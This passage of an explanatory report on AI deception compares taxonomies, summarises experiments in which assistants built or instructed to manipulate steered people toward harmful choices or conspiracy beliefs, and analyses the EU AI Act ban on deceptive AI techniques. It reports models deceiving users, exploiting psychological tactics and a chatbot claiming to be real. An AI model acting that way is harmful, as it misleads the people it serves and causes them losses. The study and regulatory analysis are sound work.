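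The paper's list of benchmarks differs slightly from its summary figures. It records ten as testing omission, which would be 20% instead of the reported 18%, and one of them, AbstentionBench, as not testing fabrication. *Behavioral and Strategic Deception in Large Language Models*, which presents much the same taxonomy, covered 35 benchmarks and found none that targeted pragmatic distortion. The counts depend on which tests the researchers include and how they code them. DarkBench, for example, is not among the 50. But the imbalance is too large for such choices to explain, so a model with excellent honesty scores may never have been tested on whether its true statements mislead people.

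### How the schemes correspond

The table gives the nearest equivalents. Few of the matches are exact.

| Category | Bell and Whaley | Park and colleagues | *AI Deception* (2025) | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating | Mimicking, inventing | None, despite the name "imitation" | Behavioural-signalling | Fabrication, but no entry for identity or feelings |
| Obfuscating | Masking, repackaging, dazzling | Unfaithful reasoning, if the hidden fact is a reason | Behavioural-signalling or internal process | Omission |
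| Tricking | Inventing, decoying | Strategic deception, if the system chose it as a means | Behavioural-signalling | Fabrication |
| Calculating | None | Strategic deception, sycophancy | Any of the three | Degree of goal-directedness |
| Reframing | Repackaging, decoying | None | Behavioural-signalling | Pragmatic distortion |

### Which scheme to use

The five categories are the best choice for a regulator, provided that one case can fall under several and that plain lies count as tricking. Four of them describe things that a customer can report and prove with a screenshot, and they suggest remedies, such as identifying the bot, stating the fee, removing the false deadline or adding the missing comparison. A regulator should not have to prove calculating to find a breach, because the company may be the only one with the evidence. Such proof matters more for deciding who is responsible and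 whether the system needs retraining.

The list should keep reframing even though it is the hardest category to prove. Starace and colleagues argue for classifying deception by its mechanism, so that misdirection isn't left out. But naming a technique doesn't establish that it is unlawful. Under the definition proposed in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, for instance, an investigator would also have to show intention and likely significant harm.

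An auditor, who has to find problems before customers do, should start from the scheme by Shi and colleagues. Their reporting template has one checklist for the seven subjects and another for the three mechanisms. An auditor can combine the two into a grid of 21 cells and mark the cells each test covers, so that the empty cells show what nobody has checked. For the shopping agent, the grid would show that a test of false product claims leaves omitted reasons untested. For consumer products, the grid needs an extra row for identity and feelings.

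The auditor can also use the 2025 survey's three signs that a false statement is more than an error: it becomes more likely when it benefits the system, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what people believe and do. A wrong price that appears whenever the agent earns a commission, and that leads customers to buy, shows all three signs, while one that appears only once does not.

A researcher who wants to know why a system deceives will learn more from the levels in Smith and colleagues, because they predict different behaviour for systems whose outputs look the same. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, conditioning is the more likely explanation. A researcher could test the companion with simulated users who tell it they don't believe it has feelings. A system that repeats the line anyway is probably following a habit, while one that switches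 to a more plausible appeal may be responding to what the user believes.

Even then, the question may stay open. Smith and colleagues doubt that current methods can reliably establish what a language model believes or wants, and point out that many experiments in effect ask the model to play a deceiver. Studies of human lying have a similar weakness. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) noted that people in laboratories lie because the experimenter asked them to, which may be quite different from choosing to lie.

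## How much do these techniques change what people decide?

A chatbot can say false things and change someone's mind without the falsehoods having caused the change. Suppose a shop's chatbot exaggerates how often washing machines break down, and 30 of every 100 customers who talk to it buy the warranty, compared with 10 of every 100 who only read the product page. The chatbot was persuasive, but the exaggeration may not have mattered, because a patient, detailed answer with the true figure might have sold as many warranties. To find out, the shop would have to compare its chatbot with one that promotes the warranty just as hard but says only true things. Many experiments measure persuasion and several count false statements, but few make that comparison.

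### Assistants with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people an assistant built on GPT-4o. Some used it to choose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others to deal with emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each task had one good option and three harmful ones. A neutral version of the assistant tried to help the user. A second version was secretly instructed to steer the user towards a harmful option, and a third had the same instruction plus a list of psychological tactics. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

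People switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of the emotional problems with the neutral assistant and in 42.3% with the secretly instructed one, an increase of about 30 per 100 decisions. Adding the tactics left the rate about the same (41.5%). For purchases, the paper gives two sets of figures, which put the increase from the secret instruction at either 27 or 33 harmful switches per 100 decisions.

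Both groups talked to an AI system, so the extra harmful choices came from the assistant's aim and not from the conversation alone. Invented facts seem to have played little part, since the assistant with the list of tactics fabricated information in only 3.9% of its replies about purchases and 1.9% of those about emotional problems. It tried to make the user feel good much more often. Most participants with a manipulative assistant seem to have believed, falsely, that it was on their side, since between 76% and 87% of them called it helpful.

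The choices were hypothetical, so they had no real effect on participants' money or friendships. The researchers also gave every assistant the participant's scores on a short personality test, which an ordinary shop would not have.

### From an odds ratio to people per hundred

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test at Google DeepMind, which covered public policy, health and finance and involved 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In the finance part, people divided an imaginary sum, such as 1,000 dollars, between a steady fund and a risky one, and Gemini 3 Pro then promoted one of the funds. For some participants, the model was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. For others, it had the same goal but was told not to deceive or invent anything.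 A comparison group read cards that argued for one fund and against the other.

Among people who had initially preferred the other fund, the paper reports an odds ratio of 3.44 for the manipulative model compared with the cards. The counts behind that number are easier to understand. Of 502 people who talked to the manipulative model, 327 moved most of their money to the fund it promoted. Of 435 who read the cards, 153 did. The difference is

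327/502 − 153/435 ≈ 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30.

About 30 more people in every 100 switched after talking to the model than after reading the cards (95% confidence interval, about 24 to 36).

The odds ratio compares something else, the number of people who switched for each person who didn't:

(327/175) / (153/282) ≈ 3.44.

The share of people who switched was about 1.9 times as large, so the 3.44 figure does not mean that 3.44 times as many people switched.

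These 30 people also shouldn't be counted as victims of deception. The model instructed not to deceive won over 314 of 504 people, or 62%, which is 27 more per 100 than the cards and not significantly fewer than the manipulative model. Most of the effect therefore came from something the two versions shared, such as the back-and-forth of a conversation or a goal that the user didn't know about. The experiment can't show whether anyone chose worse, because neither fund was the right answer.

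Manipulative instructions made a clearer difference in the health part, where people chose between two fictitious supplements. Of those who had preferred the supplement the models did not promote, 55% switched after talking to the manipulative model, 41% after talking to the model instructed not to deceive, and 46% after reading cards. But participants also rated the model instructed not to deceive as less knowledgeable and less helpful, so it may have persuaded fewer people for those reasons rather than because it was more honest.

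Manipulating more often did not reliably increase the model's influence. In the policy conversations, the model used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and 8.8% when not, yet both versions changed about the same number of minds. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief.

### Arguing for the wrong answer

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used questions with correct answers to measure whether persuasion left people worse off. In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned a reward for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others exchanged messages with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for being persuasive. For each question, the experiment randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the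 right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew the advice might be unhelpful.

| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right one | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% right. Claude's misleading arguments lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, about twice the drop that human persuaders caused, while its honest arguments raised it by about 12. In a follow-up experiment with DeepSeek v3, misleading arguments reduced correct answers from 75.3% to 57.8%.

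These figures show how honest an adviser has to be before it is worth listening to. If *h* is the share of questions on which Claude argues for the right answer, then listening to it, compared with working alone, is worth

12.2 × *h* − 15.1 × (1 − *h*)

correct answers per 100. This is above zero only if *h* is more than about 55%. The calculation assumes that people respond to each argument as they did in the experiment, where honest and misleading advice were equally likely.

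The experiment establishes that a model made people believe a falsehood by arguing for it, but provides less evidence about why the arguments worked. Claude wrote about five times as many words as the human persuaders, and Liu and colleagues tentatively link its advantage to words that express certainty, such as "completely". A persuader could also have defended a wrong answer by selecting true statements that supported it.

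### The persuasive power of information

Models can be very persuasive without instructions to mislead anyone. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had models and people argue for British policy positions in text chats, and measured how far their partners' agreement moved on a 100-point scale. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which issues to argue about, prepared for an average of eight paid hours and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the models shifted it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

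Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the groups of human persuaders. The difference reported in the paper is about 16 or 17 people per 100.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited a model's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours studying and practising against the AI system that beat them.

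*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with 19 models. The researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. In the most persuasive models, however, asking for facts made the claims less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was asked for facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

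Persuasion and inaccuracy therefore rose together. False claims may persuade people better, or a model that has to produce many more claims may get more of them wrong.

### Whether the false statements caused the change

To separate these explanations, researchers have to change how truthful a model is without changing its goal. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues included one randomised test of this kind. For some participants, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. It persuaded people no better than the same model with the ordinary instruction to provide facts. The estimated effect was 0.7 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. But the test was weak, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

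Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, changed the model's truthfulness much more. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. Fact-checking software rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The table shows the results when the researchers told the model to argue for the theory, with belief measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

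| Model | Instruction about truth | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | May lie | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | May lie | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | Accurate claims only | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May lie | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | May lie | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | May lie | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | May lie | −14.0 | 3.6% |

When GPT-4o had to use accurate claims, its persuasive effect fell by almost two thirds, partly because in some conversations it refused to promote the theory and often ended up arguing against it. In the conversations where it did argue for the theory, it dropped most of its false claims but kept 64% of its usual effect. Much of that remaining effect came from reframing, in which the model selected and arranged true statements to support a false conclusion.

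The one-third estimate is rough because Costello and colleagues recruited participants for the two versions of GPT-4o separately instead of randomly assigning them to one. The model may also have refused mainly when a theory was hard to defend with facts, which would leave theories that were easier to defend in the comparison. Still, this is the most informative test of whether falsehood itself changes minds, because the model had the same task with and without the requirement to be accurate.

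We can't settle the question from the other rows of the table, because the models differ in many ways besides honesty. But a model that lies more isn't necessarily more persuasive. Gemini 3 Pro made false claims more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and had a smaller effect.

Arguing for the truth gave the models little advantage in these conversations. GPT-4o without safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against a theory, about as much as it raised belief when it argued for one. When it was misleading participants, they rated its arguments as stronger and their trust in AI rose slightly more.

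*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,192 people. False verdicts were more persuasive when they came with explanations justifying them. These deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of falsehood, because honest and deceptive explanations argue for different conclusions.

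### What protects people

Corrections from a second AI conversation worked well in the conspiracy experiments. After GPT-4o without safeguards misled people, the researchers told them so, and the second conversation rebutted each false claim. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the experiment with newer models, corrections also preserved the benefit of conversations that had argued against a theory, so they did not simply make people doubt whatever they had just heard.

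The correction came immediately, and the researchers already knew the first conversation had been misleading. Ordinary users rarely get such help. Someone who has just bought a warranty on a chatbot's advice has no particular reason to ask for a second opinion.

The model's developer can intervene earlier. GPT-4o's standard safeguards made no significant difference, but instructing it to use accurate claims made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and barely changed how well it argued against them. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories even when it was allowed to lie, and people who talked to it believed them less afterward. This protection depends on the company that controls the model, which is a weakness if that company gains from the deception.

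Warnings and labels have had mixed results. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, they made people follow the trip-planning chatbot's steering 18 percentage points less often, but they made no significant difference with the bookselling chatbot tested by Salvi and colleagues.

A warning can also do harm by making people distrust honest advice. The quiz results give a sense of the size of this problem. Suppose an assistant argues for the right answer 90% of the time. Listening to it is then worth

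12.2 × 0.9 − 15.1 × 0.1 ≈ 9.5

extra correct answers per 100. If a general warning halves the effect of everything the assistant says, the gain falls to about 4.7, and the warning has left people worse off. A warning that cancels only the misleading arguments raises the gain to about 11. General warnings therefore help only when people would do better to ignore the source altogether. The distrust of cooperative bots that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues observed is a real case of this cost.

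Experience seems to make people more selective. Over the ten quiz questions, the share of people who followed Claude's misleading arguments fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while the share who followed its honest ones did not fall significantly. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. That figure combines good and bad advice, so some of these quiz takers may have begun to reject correct answers too. There was no similar drop after people rejected a human persuader's wrong answer.

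People who are familiar with AI systems may be harder to mislead but also harder to correct. In the conspiracy experiments, frequent users of AI changed their beliefs less than others, and people who trusted AI changed theirs more, whichever side the model argued for.

### Outside the laboratory

Most of these experiments involved small stakes or none. In the finance part of the DeepMind study, 62% of people who had talked to the manipulative model chose to invest a bonus worth about a dollar, compared with 52% of those who had read cards. People might check more carefully before investing their savings. Ethics rules prevent researchers from pushing participants towards serious losses, so experiments can't test the cases that matter most.

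A changed belief may also have little effect on what someone does. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in conspiracy theories by 23 points, but the share of participants who said they would publicly post in support of their theory rose by only about 9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In the DeepMind study, the manipulative model got about 40% of people to sign a petition supporting its side of a policy question, compared with 34% for the cards, but it did not significantly increase donations. Persuasion can get people to give real money, however. In a separate 2026 test of persuasion for a good cause, rather than deception, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for the charity Save the Children.

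The conversations were also short. Those in the 2025 political study lasted nine minutes on average, and between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an experiment on manipulative conversations with 1,035 people, participants' beliefs moved by about 16 points on average, but the experiment measured them only immediately afterwards. Months of use could strengthen an effect through repetition or weaken it as people notice the deception.

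Paid participants may be more attentive than ordinary users. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) caution that few people may choose to have a long political discussion with a chatbot. This objection is weaker for shopping or health advice, where people start the conversation because they want an answer. Responses also varied by country in the DeepMind study, where participants in India differed from those in the United Kingdom and the United States on almost every measure.

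Several of the results come from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which their developers have since replaced. Newer models aren't necessarily more dangerous or safer. The 2025 study estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would make it only 1.6 points more persuasive, less than the 3.5-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size. In the conspiracy experiments, the newer Claude Opus 4.6 promoted false theories more effectively than GPT-4o had, while GPT-5.2, also newer, usually argued against them.

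## When does the EU AI Act ban a deceptive technique?

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans deceptive techniques only if they distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to cause it. A chatbot that changes someone's decision with a false statement therefore does not automatically break the Act. Using a cloned voice to get 2,000 euros from a frightened parent probably meets these conditions, but a false "two rooms left" notice that costs a traveller 18 euros probably doesn't.

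### The conditions

The ban covers placing an AI system on the EU market, putting it into service and using it, if all of the following are true:

- The system uses a subliminal technique, which works beyond a person's consciousness, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
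- As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them, to another person or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the article. They were published on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban took effect. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), they have been available in every official EU language since 29 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a final interpretation of the Act.

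The Commission also expects a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that works on data protection, treats this link as a separate condition.

The Commission's first proposal would have banned only subliminal techniques. Amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques, financial harm and harm to groups, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The final text also covers systems that distort behaviour even if nobody set that as their objective.

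Breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines, up to 35 million euros or, for a company, up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is more. The European Commission concludes that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because breaches interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry these fines.

### Which techniques count as deceptive

The Act does not define "deceptive techniques". The Commission takes the term to mean presenting false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy. Its main example is a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to pose as someone's friend or relative, which leads to scams and significant harm.

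The word "misleading" allows the ban to cover true statements, including those used in reframing. The Commission takes inspiration from EU consumer law and notes that, under that law, the Court of Justice has held that accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision. A chatbot that truthfully says a pill "halves the risk" could therefore be using a deceptive technique.

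The definition covers omissions less clearly, because leaving out a fact does not present any information about it. But the loan assistant that leaves out a fee still gives the borrower two interest rates, which are misleading without the fee. The Commission also says that an informed decision requires knowing the available options and the risks and benefits of each, which supports the borrower's case. It would be harder to apply the definition to an assistant that recommended a lender without giving any figures.

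The guidelines also list misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people don't notice another, like the agent that talks about a vacuum cleaner's colours instead of its price. The Commission classifies misdirection as a subliminal technique, even though the customer can see the price and has only stopped looking at it.

In many cases, Article 50 of the Act requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI system. This reduces the risk of deception, but the Commission accepts that a labelled chatbot or deepfake may still distort behaviour enough to fall under the ban. Thongbue Wongbandue, who set out to meet a Meta chatbot after it assured him that it was real, lived in New Jersey, so the Act did not protect him. If a similar case arose in the EU, the company could not defend itself merely by pointing to a notice at the top of the conversation.

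### Deception that nobody intended

Article 5 refers to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", which leaves it unclear whether a deceptive technique must also be purposeful. When the Commission's guidelines list the kinds of technique, they apply "purposefully" only to "manipulative". They do not require a human purpose for either kind. A system can have its own implicit objectives under the Act, and may learn to deceive because deception improves its performance. In support, the guidelines cite Park and colleagues' survey and Ward and colleagues' paper on defining deception.

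When the washing machine chatbot gives the risk of a breakdown as 30% instead of the true 5%, the cause of the false figure therefore matters less than it would in a fraud trial. The technique is deceptive whether an employee typed in the figure or training on sales led the chatbot to exaggerate without anyone at the shop noticing.

A chatbot that got the number wrong once is more likely to escape the ban. The Commission says that a system which incidentally produces false information may not be using a deceptive technique, especially if the company that supplies it (the provider) has told users about its limits and built in safeguards. The Future of Privacy Forum summarises this exception as covering hallucinations that the provider has warned users about. Under the guidelines, the system should also be neither intended nor used for sensitive purposes where serious harm is likely, such as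 health, education or elections. The provider of a medical advice chatbot therefore could not rely on a small-print warning that it makes mistakes.

Intent still matters as evidence, because an objective of distorting behaviour is enough to meet one of the conditions. If there was no such objective, under the guidelines authorities should consider whether the provider or deployer (the organisation or person using the system, such as the shop) could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and what they did to prevent it. The test is therefore closer to one for negligence than one for fraud.

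Both companies can be responsible for the same chatbot. The Commission expects the provider of a general-purpose system to build in safeguards against foreseeable deception and to exclude prohibited uses in its terms, and it expects the shop not to bypass those safeguards. A shop that instructed a safe chatbot to invent breakdown rates would have a much weaker defence than the provider.

### Persuasion and distorted decisions

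The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. According to the European Commission, in persuasion the system's aims are open, the information is relevant and accurate, and people are free to judge it. Manipulation is usually covert, often exploits psychological weaknesses, and tends to benefit the manipulator at the other person's expense. For example, a system may openly analyse customers' emotions to give them better support, but it manipulates them if it secretly reads their emotions to offer expensive products when they are most likely to buy.

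Accuracy alone does not make influence lawful persuasion in this sense. In the Google DeepMind experiment, a model told not to deceive moved almost as many people to the investment fund it was promoting as a model told to manipulate. If users didn't know that the model was promoting a fund, even the version told not to deceive lacked the openness about objectives that the Commission expects. That alone would not make it illegal, because the ban's other conditions would also have to be met.

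The Commission's account works better as a list of indications than as a strict test. It describes persuasion as aligning both sides' interests, but a shop that sells a warranty always has some interest that the customer doesn't share. The guidelines avoid treating all such sales as manipulation by adding that common commercial practices such as advertising are not harmful manipulation in themselves. Complying with data protection and consumer law also counts in a company's favour.

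To show a material distortion, an authority must establish more than a minor influence. It doesn't have to prove that the technique changed a particular person's decision, only that it was capable of doing so. The Commission suggests considering the average member of the group the system targets, or a specific individual when the system tailors its messages to each person. Evidence can include scientific research and information about how the system affects people in real use.

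A company's own sales tests would be useful evidence. In the earlier example, a false shortage notice raised bookings from 40 to 50 per 1,000 visitors. The Commission notes that the "average consumer" in EU consumer law is not a statistical test, and no particular percentage of people has to change their behaviour. An authority could find that a reasonably careful traveller would tend to believe the notice and book sooner, and use the ten extra bookings as evidence, even if the booking site argued that so small an increase shows the average visitor ignored the notice.

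### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not an appreciable impairment of the person's ability to make an informed decision, because, the Commission explains, these vulnerabilities already reduce that ability. The technique need not be deceptive either. One of the Commission's examples is an AI toy that rewards children for increasingly dangerous challenges.

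The European Commission accepts that temporary circumstances such as unemployment or heavy debt can count as a specific economic situation. Loneliness doesn't count, because anyone can experience it. This excludes many people who are especially susceptible to a companion chatbot's appeals, though exploiting their loneliness may still fall under Article 5(1)(a). The Commission's guidelines include the example of a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it and may contribute to suicidal behaviour.

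### Five cases

The table applies Article 5(1)(a), as the Commission reads it, to one example of each kind of deception. The losses are the invented figures from the earlier calculations. The verdicts are predictions, because an authority would have to examine the facts of each case.

| Case | Loss to one person | Deceptive technique? | Different decision without it? | Significant harm? | Banned? |
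|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating: a cloned voice asks a parent for money | 2,000 euros | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Obfuscating: an assistant omits a loan fee | 300 euros | Probably | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Tricking: a booking site invents a room shortage | 18 euros | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Calculating: a sales agent learns to claim a false price floor | 100 euros | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not |
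| Reframing: a chatbot says that a pill "halves the risk" | 25 euros a year | Probably | Yes | No | Probably not |

The cloned-voice call closely resembles the Commission's example. A loss of 2,000 euros would be serious for many households, and the Commission also counts psychological harm, such as the parent's distress, and combinations of harms. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from a deployer's duties, but the caller couldn't rely on this because the Commission does not regard criminal activity as purely personal. The company that supplied the cloning software could also be in breach if it took no reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable misuse of this kind.

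The omitted fee is the most borderline case. A loss of 300 euros on a loan of 10,000 may not be significant for a borrower with a good salary, but it could be for someone already deep in debt. If the site aimed its misleading comparison at such people, Article 5(1)(b) might apply instead.

The same technique, such as the false price floor, can be legal in one market and illegal in another. In the earlier example, the lie raised the price of a used bicycle by about 12%, from 850 euros to 950. The same percentage increase on a flat worth 300,000 euros would cost the buyer about 35,000 euros, which would almost certainly be significant. A private individual selling the bicycle would have another defence, because the personal-use exemption would normally apply to them, though not to the company that supplied the agent.

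A patient who only wastes 25 euros a year on the pill suffers a minor loss. If the patient took the pill instead of an effective treatment, the harm could be physical and serious, and the misleading statement would be much more likely to break the law.

The guidelines give examples of systems that influence people without breaching Article 5. A music service that infers users' moods to recommend songs is unlikely to cause significant harm, and so are phishing exercises that teach people to recognise real attacks. The deceptive emails that Czybik and colleagues sent to university staff as part of security training would therefore probably not be banned.

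### Whether small losses add up

If a million travellers each lose 18 euros to false shortage notices, together they lose 18 million euros. The Act's wording partly supports counting this total, because it includes significant harm to a "group of persons". The Commission also lists the number of people affected among the factors that make harm significant, and it wants authorities to consider indirect effects on society.

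However, the guidelines also state that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". Together with the instruction to interpret the bans narrowly, this suggests that the number of victims can make a substantial harm weigh more heavily but can't make an 18-euro loss substantial. This is the more natural reading of the guidelines, but a court could read the Act differently and decide that a loss of 18 million euros is a significant harm to travellers as a group.

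Repeated losses to the same person are easier to count as significant harm. The Commission includes cumulative effects among its factors, and says that short-term, reversible effects may be less significant unless they happen often. A traveller who books 20 rooms a year under false pressure would lose 360 euros on average. A companion app that delays a user's departure by a minute or two does almost no harm once, but an authority could consider the effect of daily delays over years.

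Averages can also hide severe harm to a few people. Take the earlier version of the pill example in which the illness does a million euros' worth of harm, and a patient who skips the pill because the benefit looks tiny loses 70 euros on average. That sounds minor. But if a chatbot misleads a million patients into skipping the pill for a year, about

1,000,000 × (2 − 1) / 10,000 = 100

of them will fall ill who would otherwise have stayed healthy.

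Significant harm is very unlikely for any one of these patients but almost certain for the million as a group. The guidelines don't specify whether "reasonably likely" refers to one user or to all users. The second reading better fits the Commission's description of the ban as a product-safety rule, since faulty brakes are dangerous even if most drivers never have an accident. It also meets the requirement for individual effects, because each of the 100 patients suffers a serious loss.

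### Disputes over the definitions

Critics of the draft Act objected that it didn't define terms such as "deceptive techniques", so companies couldn't tell what it banned. Two groups of researchers offered definitions, and the five cases show that what the Act bans depends heavily on which definition is used.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act*, by Franklin and colleagues, defined deception as an AI system intentionally misleading people about itself. This definition would exclude the loan fee, the hotel room shortage and the pill, because the false beliefs are about products. It might cover the price floor, since the agent misrepresents its own limits. Zhong and colleagues' definition required false information of any kind, so it would cover the cloned voice, the room shortage and the price floor but not the fee or the pill. They also proposed revising Article 5(1)(a) and (b) to strengthen the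 protection.

The Commission's definition is wider than both because it includes misleading information on any subject, whether or not anyone intended to mislead. This is a clear improvement for consumers.

The Commission can also argue that a fixed definition would soon become outdated or show companies exactly how to avoid it. Its guidelines allow authorities to look at what a system does to people, and it has promised to review them regularly. But a court can disregard the guidelines. A company that designs its chatbot around them could still lose in court, and so could a consumer who relies on the wide definition of deception.

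The guidelines now leave a more serious gap on "significant harm" than on "deceptive technique". The outcome of four of the five cases depends on whether the harm is significant. The guidelines contrast bruises with injuries that seriously affect a person's health, but they make no similar comparison for financial losses and give no sum of money, even as an illustration. Examples of losses of 20, 300 and 2,000 euros, for people with different incomes, would help companies more than another definition of deception.

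*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended Article 5 to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Under the amendment, a provider is liable for results it didn't intend if people can reproduce them without significant technical changes, the provider could reasonably have foreseen them, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Article 5 is less specific about deception, for which the comparable advice on foreseeable harm and safeguards appears in the non-binding guidelines.

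### Whether the ban covers too little

In *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Tegan Cohen criticised the draft's narrow coverage. (Zhong and colleagues took their distinction between the content and form of a judgement from a different Cohen.) The final text partly addresses this criticism, because it covers far more than the subliminal techniques in the Commission's original proposal.

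The threshold for harm is still high. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the conditions for the ban are hard to meet and that some are highly subjective, such as when authorities have to judge influence on people's values and opinions. It also notes that "significant harm" is narrower than the "significant effect" that triggers certain rights under EU data protection law. In its example, automated profiling for political campaigns could have a significant effect on citizens without doing them significant harm.

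Supporters of a high threshold can reasonably reply that Article 5's penalties, which include removing a product from the market and fines of up to 7% of a company's turnover, would be out of proportion for a misleading discount banner. A lower threshold would also make companies nervous about harmless features, such as a friendly tone or a personal recommendation. And the ban doesn't have to cover deceptions that other laws already cover. Consumer law, for example, applies to misleading sales practices and, as the European Commission points out, doesn't require significant harm.

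This defence is convincing only to the extent that authorities enforce those other laws. Otherwise, a booking site that takes 18 euros from each of a million people faces less legal risk than a criminal who takes 2,000 euros from one person. The ban would then mainly target offenders who ignore the law and hide from regulators. Established companies, which are much easier to find and fine, could keep using profitable deceptions as long as each customer loses only a little money.

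The ban has an advantage against fraud that ordinary criminal law may lack, because it applies when a company places a system on the market. An authority can therefore act against the supplier of a voice-cloning tool without first finding the people who used it to make fraudulent calls. It can also act before anyone has lost money, as long as serious harm is reasonably likely.

### Enforcement

The ban applied from 2 February 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2025. About a year after the ban first applied, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced enforcement action over any of the practices in Article 5. The Forum described enforcement powers as highly scattered, with several authorities in a single country sometimes responsible for different bans.

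This is weak evidence that companies were complying. Authorities had been able to enforce the ban for only about six months, and investigations into complex software take time. Article 5 also requires regulators to show significant harm, so they may find it easier to pursue a misleading chatbot under consumer law.

People who think an AI system has deceived them can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products follow EU rules. They don't have to prove the whole case, and the authority can start an investigation without a complaint. But many victims won't complain because they don't know they were deceived, like the traveller who never learns that the hotel had dozens of empty rooms.

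The 2026 amendment moved some of this work to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees large AI models. According to the European Union, the office alone will supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions. It will also supervise systems embedded in the largest online platforms and search engines. The office can request information, carry out inspections and impose fines. If national authorities ask it to act, it has four months to say whether it will.

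This should make it easier to investigate a chatbot that millions of people use in many countries. The AI Office can look at the whole service, whereas a national authority might receive only a handful of complaints. But supervision of a single shop's chatbot may still be divided. If the shop uses a ready-made assistant from the company that developed the underlying model, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the shop. The two authorities would have to share information to find out whether a false breakdown rate came from the model's training or from the shop's instructions.

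## Which other laws apply to AI deception?

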